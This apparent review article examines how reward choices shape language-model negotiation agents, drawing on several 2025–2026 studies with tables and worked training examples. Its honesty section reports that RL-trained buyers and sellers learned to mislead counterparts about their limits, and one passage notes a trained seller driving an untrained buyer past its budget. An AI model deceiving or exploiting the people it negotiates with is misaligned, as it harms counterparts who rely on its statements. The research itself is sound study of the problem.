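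The seller's reward is the fraction of the gap between cost and list price that it captures, up to a cap. As in the April paper, failing to reach a deal earns 0, and an offer below cost earns −1. During the first 12 training steps, the seller learned to stop offering prices below cost, an error that had ended about a quarter of its negotiations. From step 12 to step 30, its deal rate rose from about 46% to 62%, but the deals were at prices barely above cost. Its prices rose substantially only after step 30.

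The buyer in the April paper learned in the opposite order, first making harder demands and later reaching more agreements. A likely reason is that the two agents trained against different partners. The buyer faced an agreeable seller, so the quickest way to raise its reward was to offer less. The seller faced three hard bargainers and at first closed few deals, so it could gain most quickly by selling at any price above cost.

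By the end of training, the seller had also learned to identify the buyer with the most money. In one test, it was selling a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. The seller asked each buyer for the full list price. One buyer raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. Before training, the same model had negotiated with only one buyer and sold the caddy for $19.

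With familiar buyers, the trained seller closed 82.8% of deals and earned an average reward of 0.58. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 closed 68.0% and earned 0.12. The researchers then changed the setting. The seller now had nine messages and five buyers, who were drawn from three stages of the April training run. The buyers could open at any price, and their budgets followed a different distribution.

| Seller in the new setting | Deals | Share of the gap between cost and list price, per deal | Average reward |
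|---|---|---|---|
| Trained seller | 70.7% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Same model before training | 73.7% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 95.1% | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The new setting made agreement easier for most sellers. GPT-5.1's deal rate rose by 27 percentage points, and the untrained model's more than doubled. The trained seller's deal rate fell by 12 points, to slightly below that of the untrained model. Since GPT-5.1 sold the item 95% of the time, a profitable deal must have been possible in nearly all of these negotiations.

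*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* describes this behaviour as strategic selectivity, meaning that the seller turns down low-profit deals to protect its margin. But an unsold item earns nothing in this game, so any price above cost is better than no sale. Refusing a low offer makes sense only if it gives the seller a good enough chance of a higher one. The trained seller earned a higher average reward than GPT-5.1, but that doesn't show that it refused the right offers.

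### Training the buyer, the seller or both

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer, as a seller, and in both roles at once. In each round of their game, the buyer and seller simultaneously send a message and name a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. The reward is the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal. The buyer's maximum price is always above the seller's minimum, so every failed negotiation forgoes a possible gain.

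The researchers trained the buyer in games where it knew both sides' limits and the seller knew only its own, and trained the seller in the reverse case. They also compared GRPO with CISPO, a related training method in which every word of an attempt contributes to the update.

Both training methods lowered the buyer's average price by about 45% of the surplus, but the buyer trained with CISPO had a deal rate 6 percentage points higher. The same reward can therefore lead to different breakdown rates, depending on the training method.

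Training the seller with GRPO raised prices by 35% of the surplus, and the deal rate fell by 13 percentage points. With CISPO, prices rose by 47% of the surplus and the deal rate fell by 28 points. The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the most the buyer should have paid. The game did not stop the untrained buyer from exceeding its own limit, and its average payoff fell from 63% of the surplus to −3%. The reward counted only the seller's gain, so the seller had no reason to avoid this.

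In joint training, one model played both buyer and seller and learned from negotiating with itself. An own-share reward does not favour an even split or any other division of the surplus. The price moved in the seller's favour in most conditions. When neither side knew the other's limit, it rose by 15% of the surplus with GRPO and 23% with CISPO.

The jointly trained model also closed fewer deals with itself than the untrained model had. In price haggling, only failed talks reduce the total payoff. With CISPO, in games where only the buyer knew both limits, the total fell from 90% to 83% of the available surplus. The seller gained 15 percentage points, but the buyer lost 22. The total fell most, by 14 points, when the jointly trained CISPO model sold to the untrained one and neither knew the other's limit. The seller gained 13 points and the buyer lost 27.

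#### Honesty and the role of messages

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to rate how truthful each agent was about its own limit. On the scale, 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 2 means withholding information without lying. The untrained model averaged about 2. In the conditions each agent had trained in, training lowered the buyer's rating by 0.35 points and the seller's by 0.44 with GRPO and 0.72 with CISPO. The reward had no term for deception, but misleading the other side apparently helped the agents get a better deal, as with the feigned interest in 2017.

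The direction of this result is better supported than its size. A second model, GLM 5.2, ranked the agents in nearly the same order but often differed on what counted as lying rather than misleading. In the only human check, one of the researchers rated 20 negotiations. When the buyer was trained with CISPO, the untrained seller's honesty rating also fell, by about 0.1 points, so not all of the change in ratings reflects what the trained agent learned.

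The researchers then removed the messages and let the agents exchange only prices, which bears on the claim that trained buyers succeed through persuasion. In the condition it had trained in, the CISPO buyer's average price was 22% of the surplus below the midpoint with messages and 1% below without them. The GRPO buyer's average was 15% below in both cases. So only one of the two trained buyers depended on language, although both had the same reward. The CISPO seller could still get high prices without messages, but its deal rate fell from 76% to 30%.

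### Ranked and raw rewards

These results also depend on how Miceli-Barone and colleagues processed the rewards before updating the model. They had the model negotiate each scenario 16 times and replaced the rewards with ranks from worst to best, to keep a single extreme result from distorting training. But ranking also changes how much a better price counts relative to reaching an agreement.

Suppose four attempts earn 0, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and the first is a failed negotiation. With raw rewards, GRPO's adjusted scores are about −1.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Training encourages all three deals and mainly discourages the failure. If ranks replace the raw rewards, the adjusted scores are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The deal at 0.70 is now below average, and the step from 0.75 to 0.80 matters as much as the step from no deal to 0.70. Ranking can therefore push an agent towards harder bargaining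 even though its reward is still its own share.

In the paper's Appendix F, the researchers trained the buyers again without ranks. The table shows the change from the untrained model, with prices and payoffs as fractions of the surplus.

| Change after buyer training | GRPO, ranked | GRPO, raw | CISPO, ranked | CISPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −0.45 | −0.37 | −0.46 | −0.40 |
| Buyer's payoff | +0.34 | +0.32 | +0.37 | +0.33 |
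| Buyer's honesty rating | −0.35 | −0.30 | −0.36 | −0.18 |

The own-share reward was enough to produce hard bargaining, since most of the price effect remained without ranking. Ranking made the bargaining harder, and with CISPO it made honesty fall twice as much. With GRPO, ranking lowered the price by a further 9% of the surplus but raised the buyer's payoff by only 2%, possibly because the harder bargaining also caused more talks to fail.

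### The balance between price and agreement

Liu and colleagues say their buyer learns that a moderate but reliable reward is better than risking deadlock. If this is right, a designer does not need to add a term for agreement, because the own-share reward already gives the agent a reason to avoid deadlock. The ten-coin example partly supports this, because its own-share agent does best by stopping at 6 coins. But a trained agent learns the chance of agreement from its training partner, and another counterpart may refuse much sooner.

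The 2026 agents found a good balance with familiar partners. The April buyer closed as many deals as GPT-5.4 and took almost twice as much of the surplus in each. But with unfamiliar partners, both the buyer and the multi-buyer seller failed to close many deals that other models could reach. The unfamiliar buyers in the July test were closely related to the training buyers, so the test was fairly mild.

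An agent can lose deals and still bargain well. If a failed deal pays nothing, an owner who cares only about money would still prefer the trained buyer's 41% of the surplus to GPT-5.4's 18%. The 2017 agent had no such advantage, because it earned less when negotiating with people than the imitation model it started from.

Even the successful agents may have demanded too much. The trained buyer got about 54% of the surplus per deal, but it could have earned the same average with only 45% if it had matched the 91.4% deal rate that the GPT-5.4 buyer achieved with the same seller. The multi-buyer seller could likewise have accepted 57% of the gap between cost and list price instead of 77% if this had raised its deal rate to GPT-5.1's level. Neither paper tested whether smaller demands would have raised deal rates this much.

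The seller lost more than the trained buyer gained. The GPT-5.4 seller kept about 73% of the available surplus on average with the GPT-5.4 buyer, but about 34% with the trained buyer. Of the 39 percentage points the seller lost, 23 went to the buyer and 16 went to neither side because more talks failed. An own-share reward counts the buyer's gain but ignores the seller's loss and the surplus that neither side received.

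One remedy is to change the reward for failure. Tabacof and Joglekar, for example, also reward their sellers for their own gain but add a fixed penalty when there is no deal. Another is to change the training partner. Bergemann and colleagues warn that an agent trained against a single fixed opponent may learn to exploit that opponent, and they suggest training against several models or earlier versions of the agent. Fewer talks failed when Chawla and colleagues gave their selfish agent an uncompromising training partner, which is some evidence for changing the partner.

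## How the reward scores a failed negotiation

A designer who rewards an agent for its own share still has to choose scores for talks that end without a deal, deals that lose the agent money, and deals that take long to reach. These choices can change the agent's behaviour as much as the main reward term does. The table applies four scoring rules to the same outcomes.

| Scoring rule | Loss-making deal | No deal | Deal worth 20% of the surplus | Deal worth 60% |
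|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for losses and for no deal | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Penalty of 0.5 for no deal | 0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Penalty of 1 for breaking the agent's own limit | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Penalty of 0.5 for any deal below 40% | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

If selling below cost and reaching no deal both score zero, the agent has no reason to prefer walking away. If only reaching no deal is penalized, the agent scores higher by selling at a loss. With the 40% threshold, the agent scores higher by walking away than by accepting some profitable deals.

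### Zero or a penalty for no deal

A failed negotiation usually scores zero, which in Deal or No Deal is also the players' real payoff. Designers describe this same score differently when they instruct language models. *IB-RL* (2026) tells its agent that a moderate deal is preferable to no deal, which encourages agreement. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) points out that zero is better than a negative payoff, which encourages refusal.

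An agent that scores zero for a failed negotiation still forgoes the reward it could have earned from a deal. When the best available offer is poor, that reward is small, so a score of zero gives the agent little incentive to accept the offer.

If the reward ignores the outcome, a failed negotiation may not lower the agent's reward. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) trained agents in Deal or No Deal using rewards from a language model, and produced several bargaining styles. In one example, a stubborn agent kept asking for the hat and one ball while its partner kept asking for the hat. The partner ended the talks, and both scored zero points.

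A penalty for no deal lowers demands. If p is the chance that the counterpart accepts a demand of d coins and k is the penalty, the expected reward is

p·d − (1 − p)·k = p·(d + k) − k.

The final −k is the same for every demand, so the penalty works like a bonus of k coins for reaching a deal. The table adds two penalties to the ten-coin example, with the best demand in bold.

| Demand | Chance of acceptance | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 20 |
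|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 3.96 | 3.91 | **3.76** |
| 5 | 0.95 | 4.75 | **4.50** | 3.75 |
| 6 | 0.85 | **5.10** | 4.35 | 2.10 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 4.90 | 3.40 | −1.10 |

Any penalty above 3.5 coins lowers the best demand from 6 to 5 and cuts the breakdown rate from 15% to 5%. Lowering the best demand to 4 requires a penalty of almost 20 coins, nearly twice the whole pool, because few failures remain to prevent.

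With a fixed pool, a penalty of 5 coins for failing to agree has the same effect on demands as a prosocial weight of one third. The effects differ when the players value items differently, because the penalty makes every agreement better than no deal by the same additional amount, whatever the other side gets.

Scoring a failed negotiation at zero causes the opposite problem for an owner with another buyer waiting, because it trains the agent to settle for too little. If failure is really worth 2 coins to that owner, the best demand rises to 7.

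Penalizing failed negotiations also changes how GRPO treats poor deals. Suppose four attempts score 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, where the 0 is a failed negotiation. Training then discourages the deal at 0.2. If the failure scores −1 instead, the adjusted scores are about −1.7, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, so training encourages all three deals. The agent is then likely to concede faster when talks are going badly.

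The penalty is risky in scenarios with no surplus, where the agent should walk away. Suppose seven of eight attempts correctly end without a deal and score −0.5, while one ends in a sale below cost and scores 0. GRPO gives each refusal an advantage of about −0.4 and the loss-making sale an advantage of about 2.6. A designer can prevent this by penalising losses more heavily than failures, or by penalising failure only when a deal was possible.

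Experimental evidence on such penalties is weak. Bansal, Breisch and Nguyen (2026), in *ASU - AI for Business*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on CaSiNo, a task in which two campers divide food, water and firewood. Walking away scored −1, while deals scored between −0.5 and 1.5, so even a worthless deal scored higher than walking away. The trained model reached agreement in 93.0% of 200 negotiations, compared with 91.5% for the untrained model, a difference of three negotiations. The reward function also gave points for ambitious proposals that the other side refused, and running out of turns carried no penalty, so the small rise in agreement is poor evidence of the penalty's effect.

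### Deals that break the agent's own limit

In their formal model, Bergemann and colleagues assign a payoff of minus infinity to a deal that breaks the agent's limit. Their training reward gives the same deal a utility of zero:

R = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility.

Parsing is the share of messages that contain a valid command, and execution is the share of those commands that run successfully. Consistency falls if the agent accepts a worse offer than one it rejected earlier, or proposes terms worse than those its opponent has already refused. Utility is the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal. An agent that makes no errors therefore earns 1.5 if the negotiation fails and 1.9 if it gets 40% of the surplus. A sale below cost with no other errors also earns 1.5.

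The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. It then trained with GRPO, playing buyer or seller at random against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The tests covered the original, imitation-trained and reinforcement-trained versions of both models. Each version played both roles against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, an OpenAI model not used as an opponent in training. Each combination of version, role and opponent was tested on 400 scenarios with a surplus and 400 without, for a total of 19,200 negotiations. The table shows the results against GPT-4.1 when a surplus existed.

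| Model and role | Stage | Deal rate | Share of surplus per deal | Average share, with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | Original | 70.0% | 22.4% | 15.7% |
| | Imitation | 86.3% | 40.8% | 35.2% |
| | Reinforcement | 69.8% | 20.4% | 14.2% |
| 8B seller | Original | 80.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| | Imitation | 70.3% | 60.6% | 42.5% |
| | Reinforcement | 78.3% | 31.7% | 24.8% |
| 14B buyer | Original | 97.3% | 23.3% | 22.7% |
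| | Imitation | 71.8% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| | Reinforcement | 95.5% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| 14B seller | Original | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38.3% |
| | Imitation | 49.3% | 58.0% | 28.6% |
| | Reinforcement | 99.0% | 40.2% | 39.8% |

*The last column multiplies the deal rate by the share per deal.*

Imitation roughly doubled the share of the surplus in most cases and lowered the deal rate for every agent except the 8B buyer. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes.

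Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the utility term. They argue that training favours closing a deal because closing can earn a positive reward, while walking away always earns zero. Accepting a loss-making deal also earns zero, so the reward gives the model no incentive to refuse one.

The 8B seller's behaviour fits this explanation. When no worthwhile deal existed, the original model sold below its limit to GPT-4.1 in 4.0% of negotiations. Imitation cut the rate to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning returned it to 4.0%. Against o3-mini, the rate went from 4.0% to 0.25% and then to 6.5%. GRPO could not train the seller to refuse losing deals in these scenarios, because the utility term was zero whether the seller walked away or took a loss.

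But the 14B seller, trained on the same reward, never broke its limit in more than 0.25% of these negotiations. The tied zeros therefore allow violations but aren't enough to cause them. Model size may not explain the difference either, since the researchers updated all of the 8B model's parameters but less than 1% as many in the 14B model.

The average shares are harder to explain. The utility term rewards exactly this average, yet the average fell during reinforcement learning for three of the four agents. The 8B buyer got worse terms and fewer deals, which a bias towards closing deals cannot explain. Only the 14B seller gained by accepting less in return for more agreements.

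Something else must have contributed. The terms for valid commands and consistent offers are worth up to 1.5 points, so improvements there may have outweighed losses on price. Training also penalised the models for moving away from their imitation-trained versions, which makes their return to the original results more puzzling. The paper's appendix is also hard to reconcile with the test results. It describes violations falling from over 30% to under 5% early in reinforcement learning, but the imitation-trained models broke their limits in at most 1.25% of test negotiations.

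A reward of zero for no deal does not by itself make agents accept poor terms. The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues learned to take a much larger share with the same reward for no deal, although it was also penalized for going over budget and faced an agreeable opponent.

Bergemann and colleagues propose either an explicit penalty for breaking the limit or training agents to respect limits before rewarding them for surplus, but they tested neither. In theory, the penalty should leave opening demands almost unchanged, because most openings are far from the limit. It should mainly stop concessions at the limit and increase refusals when no surplus exists. It could also make negotiations fail when the surplus is small, if a model that makes arithmetic mistakes learns to keep a safe distance from its limit.

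### High demands and high deal rates

A reward that discourages high demands does not necessarily produce more deals. Bergemann and colleagues also ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five general-purpose models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the others opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs. It still closed the most deals of any seller (95.6%) and took the largest share of the surplus from those deals (77.0%).

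After opening high, o3 gave up 55% of its remaining room per round, the fastest rate among the sellers. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded most slowly, at 43%, and had the lowest deal rate, at 91.7%. This fits the idea that a seller can ask for a lot and still reach agreement if it comes down in time.

The pattern was different for buyers. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, at 67% per round, yet closed the fewest deals (86.4%) and took the smallest share of the surplus (24.3%). o3 was again the most successful, closing 98.0% of deals and taking 47.2% of the surplus, although Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with slightly tougher offers.

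Five models are too few to separate the effect of high openings from other traits that make a model good at bargaining. Still, the results are a reason to test a no-deal penalty before relying on it, since lower openings may give away surplus without adding many agreements. High deal rates also need checking, because some of the deals may be made at a loss. When no surplus existed, sellers facing o3 sold below cost in 5.0% of negotiations, and GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5%.

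### Training agents to refuse poor deals

*The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous 2026 submission to the language-processing conference EMNLP, penalises deals that are profitable but poor. It builds on the textbook principle that a negotiator should refuse any deal worse than their best alternative, known as the BATNA, but replaces that alternative with a fixed threshold of 40% of the highest score the agent could get. A deal at or above the threshold earns its score as a fraction of that maximum, a deal below it earns −0.5, and failing to reach a deal earns 0.

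The threshold applies only when the players divide items. In price haggling the agent keeps an own-share reward, because a threshold would punish deals with thin margins. That reward turns negative if the buyer exceeds its budget, and can fall to −1. In one negotiation, an untrained buyer with a budget of $3,150 agreed to pay $4,250 for a used Volvo.

The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-30B on two price tasks and two item-division tasks. One copy had the threshold and the other had an own-share reward throughout. Both trained against a fixed copy of the original model. The tests used 100 scenarios per task and added a job interview task that neither agent had seen in training.

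| Task | Own share, training opponent | Threshold, training opponent | Own share, GPT-5.4 | Threshold, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.55 (90%) | 0.70 (78%) | 0.57 (98%) | 0.72 (87%) |
| CaSiNo | 0.58 (78%) | 0.58 (76%) | 0.50 (96%) | 0.57 (77%) |
| Job interview | 0.63 (91%) | 0.70 (83%) | 0.54 (98%) | 0.60 (99%) |
| Amazon prices | 0.47 (75%) | 0.80 (79%) | −0.02 (86%) | 0.01 (87%) |
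| Craigslist prices | 0.60 (89%) | 0.65 (87%) | 0.22 (98%) | 0.32 (92%) |

*Average share, with the deal rate in brackets. The threshold applied in training to Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo.*

In Deal or No Deal, the threshold agent closed fewer deals but got better terms. The shares appear to be averages over closed deals. If so, counting failures as zero gives averages of 0.55 for the threshold agent and 0.50 for the own-share agent. Against GPT-5.4, the averages were 0.63 and 0.56. In CaSiNo, the threshold agent did slightly worse by this measure against both opponents. With 100 scenarios per task, differences this small could be due to chance.

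The largest gain was on Amazon prices, where the two agents had the same reward. The threshold agent opened at 36% of its budget and the own-share agent at 59%. The paper suggests that willingness to walk away carried over from the item tasks, but it does not test this. Two training runs can also differ by chance. The advantage nearly disappeared against GPT-5.4, when both buyers paid about their whole budget on average.

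Two CaSiNo conversations illustrate the intended effect. The threshold agent won 23 of a possible 36 points. The own-share agent gave up all the firewood, its most valuable item, and settled for 11 points, or 31%. It privately reasoned that a worse deal was better than risking ending up with nothing, which was correct under its reward. Under the threshold reward, the same deal would have scored −0.5. However, the two conversations are not closely comparable, because the counterpart pressed for water in one and firewood in the other.

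Despite the paper's title, the trained agent rarely walked away. Against GPT-5.4, it did so in at most 4% of negotiations on any task. In many of its other failed negotiations, it repeated the same terms until the talks ended. The threshold seems to have done more to slow the agent's concessions than to help it learn when to leave.

Refusing a 30% deal helps the owner only if it leads to a better offer, either in the same talks or elsewhere. In these games the owner actually gets nothing without a deal, so a refusal that ends the talks loses the 30%. An owner with a good alternative might want a threshold well above 40%. The paper checked other thresholds only by rescoring finished negotiations, without training new agents.

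### Turn limits and discounts for time

A turn limit puts pressure on an agent even if the reward has no term for time. The last turn works like the ultimatum game, so the side making the final offer can demand more and the other has to concede. A short limit can also cause breakdowns if both sides hold out too long.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) gives this behaviour to a rule-based negotiator. On its last turn, the program accepts any offer above its floor. Before that, it accepts offers above

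floor + (target − floor) × (1 − t/T)^γ,

where t is the current turn, T the number of turns available and γ a number greater than 1. For a seller with a target of $100, a floor of $60 and γ = 2, the threshold is already down to $70 halfway through. The paper describes a threshold that falls slowly at first and quickly near the end, but that would require γ below 1.

A counterpart that may leave early has a similar effect. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the counterpart can walk out during the second half of the rounds if it finds the agent's offer unacceptable. The risk grows as the offer gets worse and the deadline approaches. An agent trained under this rule would have a reason to make an acceptable offer by the halfway point, but no reason to concede beyond that.

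Limits on a model's memory can also create an unplanned deadline. Bergemann and colleagues stopped any training conversation that grew too long and gave it a total reward of 0, although an error-free walk-away earned 1.5. At first, about 3.2% of conversations ended this way. The researchers prevented these conversations from changing the model directly, but a zero still lowers the average reward for its group of eight attempts. If the other seven are error-free failures, each gets an adjusted score of about 0.4, and training makes such failures more likely.

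A time discount adds pressure to settle from the first round. At a factor of 0.95 per round, 8 coins received three rounds from now are worth 6.86 today, so an own-share agent should prefer 7 coins immediately. It should concede faster and risk fewer breakdowns, but a patient counterpart can exploit its impatience.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers shows how large this loss can be. Each side offers the other just enough that it would gain nothing by waiting. If the agent proposes first, its share is (1 − c)/(1 − a·c), where a is its own discount factor and c is the counterpart's. If both factors are 0.95, the agent gets 51% of the surplus. If the designer lowers only the agent's factor to 0.90, its share falls to 34%. The model assumes that both sides know these factors, but its prediction about patience has some empirical support. Bergemann and colleagues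 cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers paid lower prices.

Discounting can also undermine a penalty for no deal. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, a penalty of 5 coins counts as only 3 if it comes ten rounds later. An agent that expects the talks to fail therefore scores better by stalling than by leaving. A small fixed penalty for each round would avoid this, because every extra round would add to the total penalty.

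## Rewarding a higher score than the other side

A reward for beating the other side turns a negotiation into a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss. In Deal or No Deal, a deal worth 8 points to one player and 7 to the other gives them 15 points in total, while a failed negotiation gives them none. Under a margin reward, the players earn 1 and −1 for that deal, as they do under a win-or-loss reward. The players' rewards add up to zero whether or not they agree, so they have no shared reason to reach a deal. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that cooperation has no benefit in a two-player zero-sum game.

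### Why developers reward wins

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to train language models on zero-sum games: a program can determine who won without a human judge, play produces unlimited data, and a model playing both sides always faces an opponent as strong as itself.

Relative scores also suit public rankings. Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced *TextArena*, a collection of more than 57 text games, several of them about bargaining. They argue that models eventually reach the top of any fixed test, but that a ranking has no upper limit as long as some models are better than others. Their leaderboard updates a model's estimated skill after every match.

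Zero-sum scoring also lets developers reuse the self-play methods that programs used to master Go and chess. In some two-player zero-sum games, self-play provably leads to an optimal strategy, given enough computation. Such a strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. This guarantee doesn't hold when both sides can gain, because the agent may learn habits that work only with copies of itself.

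### How TextArena decides who won a negotiation

In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe two of TextArena's bargaining games, on which they trained models. In one, Negotiation, each player has a stock of wheat, wood, sheep, brick and ore, and a private value for each. The players have ten turns in total to talk and trade. The player with the higher payoff wins, and the game is a draw if the payoffs are equal or the players reach the turn limit. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so two players who never trade get 0 each.

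In one sample game, a player values ore at 37 and bricks at 25. In another, a player values ore at 40 and bricks at 20. Suppose these two met, the first player offered ore for bricks, and the game compared their gains from trading.

| Trade | First player's gain | Second player's gain | Total gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | Draw |
| 3 ore for 5 bricks | 14 | 20 | 34 | Second player wins |
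| 4 ore for 7 bricks | 27 | 20 | 47 | First player wins |
| 8 ore for 14 bricks | 54 | 40 | 94 | First player wins |

Both players gain from every trade in the table, but one always loses the game and would have had a higher relative score by refusing. Relative-score agents can agree only to trades that produce a tie, and the smallest such trade of ore for bricks is 45 ore for 77 bricks, far more than the sample players hold. In the real game, players cannot see each other's values, so a player may accept a losing trade by mistake.

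In Two Dollar, the players have ten rounds to divide $2.00, and each has secret instructions. Again, the player with the higher payoff wins. The game is a draw if the players reach the round limit or split the money evenly, so a player earns the same reward for taking home $1.00 as for taking home nothing.

A player's instructions can conflict with the higher-payoff rule. One player is told that a deal worth at least $0.80 is a victory and that no deal is a failure. If it accepts $0.90, it meets that goal but loses under the rule. It would do better under the rule by refusing every offer, which earns a draw.

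### Three rewards in Deal or No Deal

In 2024 Liao and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal with three versions of the reward x + w·y. They then paid crowdworkers to play against the models trained on own share and joint surplus, and collected 1,175 conversations. The table shows results before and after training.

| Reward | Average reward in self-play | Agreement in self-play | Average reward with people | Agreement with people |
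|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own share (w = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Joint surplus (w = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Margin (w = −1) | Always 0 | Rose during training | Not reported | About 5% after training |

*The joint-surplus reward counts both players' points. Its 11.6 with people is the peak during training, while the 64.0% agreement rate is from the end.*

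The own-share model improved mainly by completing more games. In games with people, its scores rose over training only when failed negotiations were included. Even so, two copies of it earned about 11.6 points between them, close to the 12.1 that the joint-surplus reward produced.

The margin-trained model learned to reach deals with itself, but in preliminary tests about 95% of its games with people ended without one. The researchers therefore skipped the full human study and had each version play 100 games against GPT-4. The model showed no significant improvement in those games.

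The cause was that the model had learned to enter the other player's items at the end of a game, when each player is supposed to enter the items it will take itself. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that she gets the hat and the balls and he gets the two books. If both make this mistake, Alice enters the books and Bob enters the hat and the balls. The entries still fit together, so the game records a deal, although each player receives what the other was meant to have. If Alice is the model and Bob is a person who enters his own items, both enter the two books, and the game records a failure.

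Liao and colleagues trace the habit to a shortage of successful games to learn from. At an agreement rate of 6.8%, 500 games produce 34 deals. With an own-share reward, both sides of most deals score above average, so the model has up to 68 dialogues to imitate. A margin reward leaves at most 34, because only one side of a deal can outscore the other. The researchers added tied deals, but a few unusual successes could still shape what the model learned.

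The 95% failure rate is therefore weak evidence that a margin reward teaches agents to refuse deals that give them a lower score than the other side. Most of the failures may have been mistakes in filling in the final form. The experiment does show that a margin reward can make a basic task harder to learn, because the same starting model learned to complete the task when rewarded for its own share.

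### Training on wins in 2025 and 2026

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and TextArena's Negotiation. One model played both sides, with the same reward of 1, 0 or −1. Since moving first can be an advantage, the training program kept a separate running average of the reward for each side in each game and subtracted that average from each result. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, its average is 0.2, so a win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2.

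In Negotiation, the model trained only on that game won 39.1% of matches against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 15.6% before training. A standard instruction-tuned model with no game training won 46.2%. Liu, Yu and colleagues list five resources for the game, but Wang and colleagues say that *SPIRAL* reduced them to two.

#### The impasse in training

Wang and colleagues set out to overcome a stall in training. If nearly every game ends in a draw, the running average is close to 0 and so is almost every adjusted reward, so the model has almost nothing to learn from. The same happens if the first player always wins, because its average rises to 1.

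The researchers detect the stall with a measure they call match entropy. It equals 1 when wins, draws and losses are equally common and 0 when every game ends the same way. With 98% draws, 1% wins and 1% losses, it is about 0.10.

Their method, DEPT, takes effect when match entropy is low and the average reward has stopped changing. At full strength, it subtracts the highest running average seen so far from the reward for the most common result, and the lowest from the rewards for the others. If draws dominate and those averages are 0.3 and −0.5, a draw counts as −0.3, a win as 1.5 and a loss as −0.5. This gives the model an incentive to avoid draws, although a draw still scores better than a loss.

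Wang and colleagues attribute the stall to the huge number of possible conversations, which makes good strategies hard to find. The reward could also explain it, because two skilled players who both refuse to fall behind should draw every game. The training curves fit this explanation, since games grew longer while the win rate against a Gemini model fell, as would happen if the agents talked until the turn limit. But the paper does not report which result became most common, so the stall may have had a different cause.

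DEPT raised win rates in both bargaining games. The table shows averages against GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models.

| Model and game | Before training | SPIRAL's method | DEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Negotiation | 1.0% | 16.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, Negotiation | 5.7% | 17.3% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Two Dollar | 1.6% | 27.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Two Dollar | 2.1% | 26.2% | 36.5% |

The comparison in Negotiation gives SPIRAL's method an advantage. Its results got worse late in training, so the researchers reported its best version, but they used the final version of DEPT.

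#### Generated negotiation games

Li and colleagues use a language model to write new games inside three fixed templates, one of which covers trading resources with private values. The model can write rules for legal moves and for who wins, but cannot change the code that assigns rewards. A test also confirms that the two players' rewards add up to zero, so a negotiation game that rewarded both players for a good trade could not enter the collection.

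The project produced 26 new games and 336 variants, including variants based on the SPIRAL games. The researchers trained a small model to imitate a larger one playing these games, then trained it through self-play with the same reward. They evaluated the resulting model on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

### What a win rate leaves out

*SPIRAL* and *Breaking the Impasse* report win rates and reasoning scores, but not how many negotiations ended in a trade or how much the two sides gained together. The main results of *GAMESMITH* are only reasoning scores. These papers also omit opening demands, concession speed and exploitability, so they show little about how the agents bargain.

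A win-scored agent has no reason to enlarge the surplus, and its win rate can hide this problem. In the ore-and-brick example, trading 8 ore for 14 bricks doubles both players' gains compared with trading 4 for 7, but the first player earns a reward of 1 either way. A margin agent in the same position would prefer the larger trade because it doubles the lead from 7 to 14. However, it would also prefer a deal that gave it 20 and the other side nothing to one that gave it 54 and the other side 40.

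The other problem is that an agent rewarded for winning prefers no deal to one that gives it the lower score. Under this reward, the first player should refuse 3 ore for 5 bricks, although it would gain 14. Negotiations therefore break down more often, even when the total gain is fixed, as in Two Dollar.

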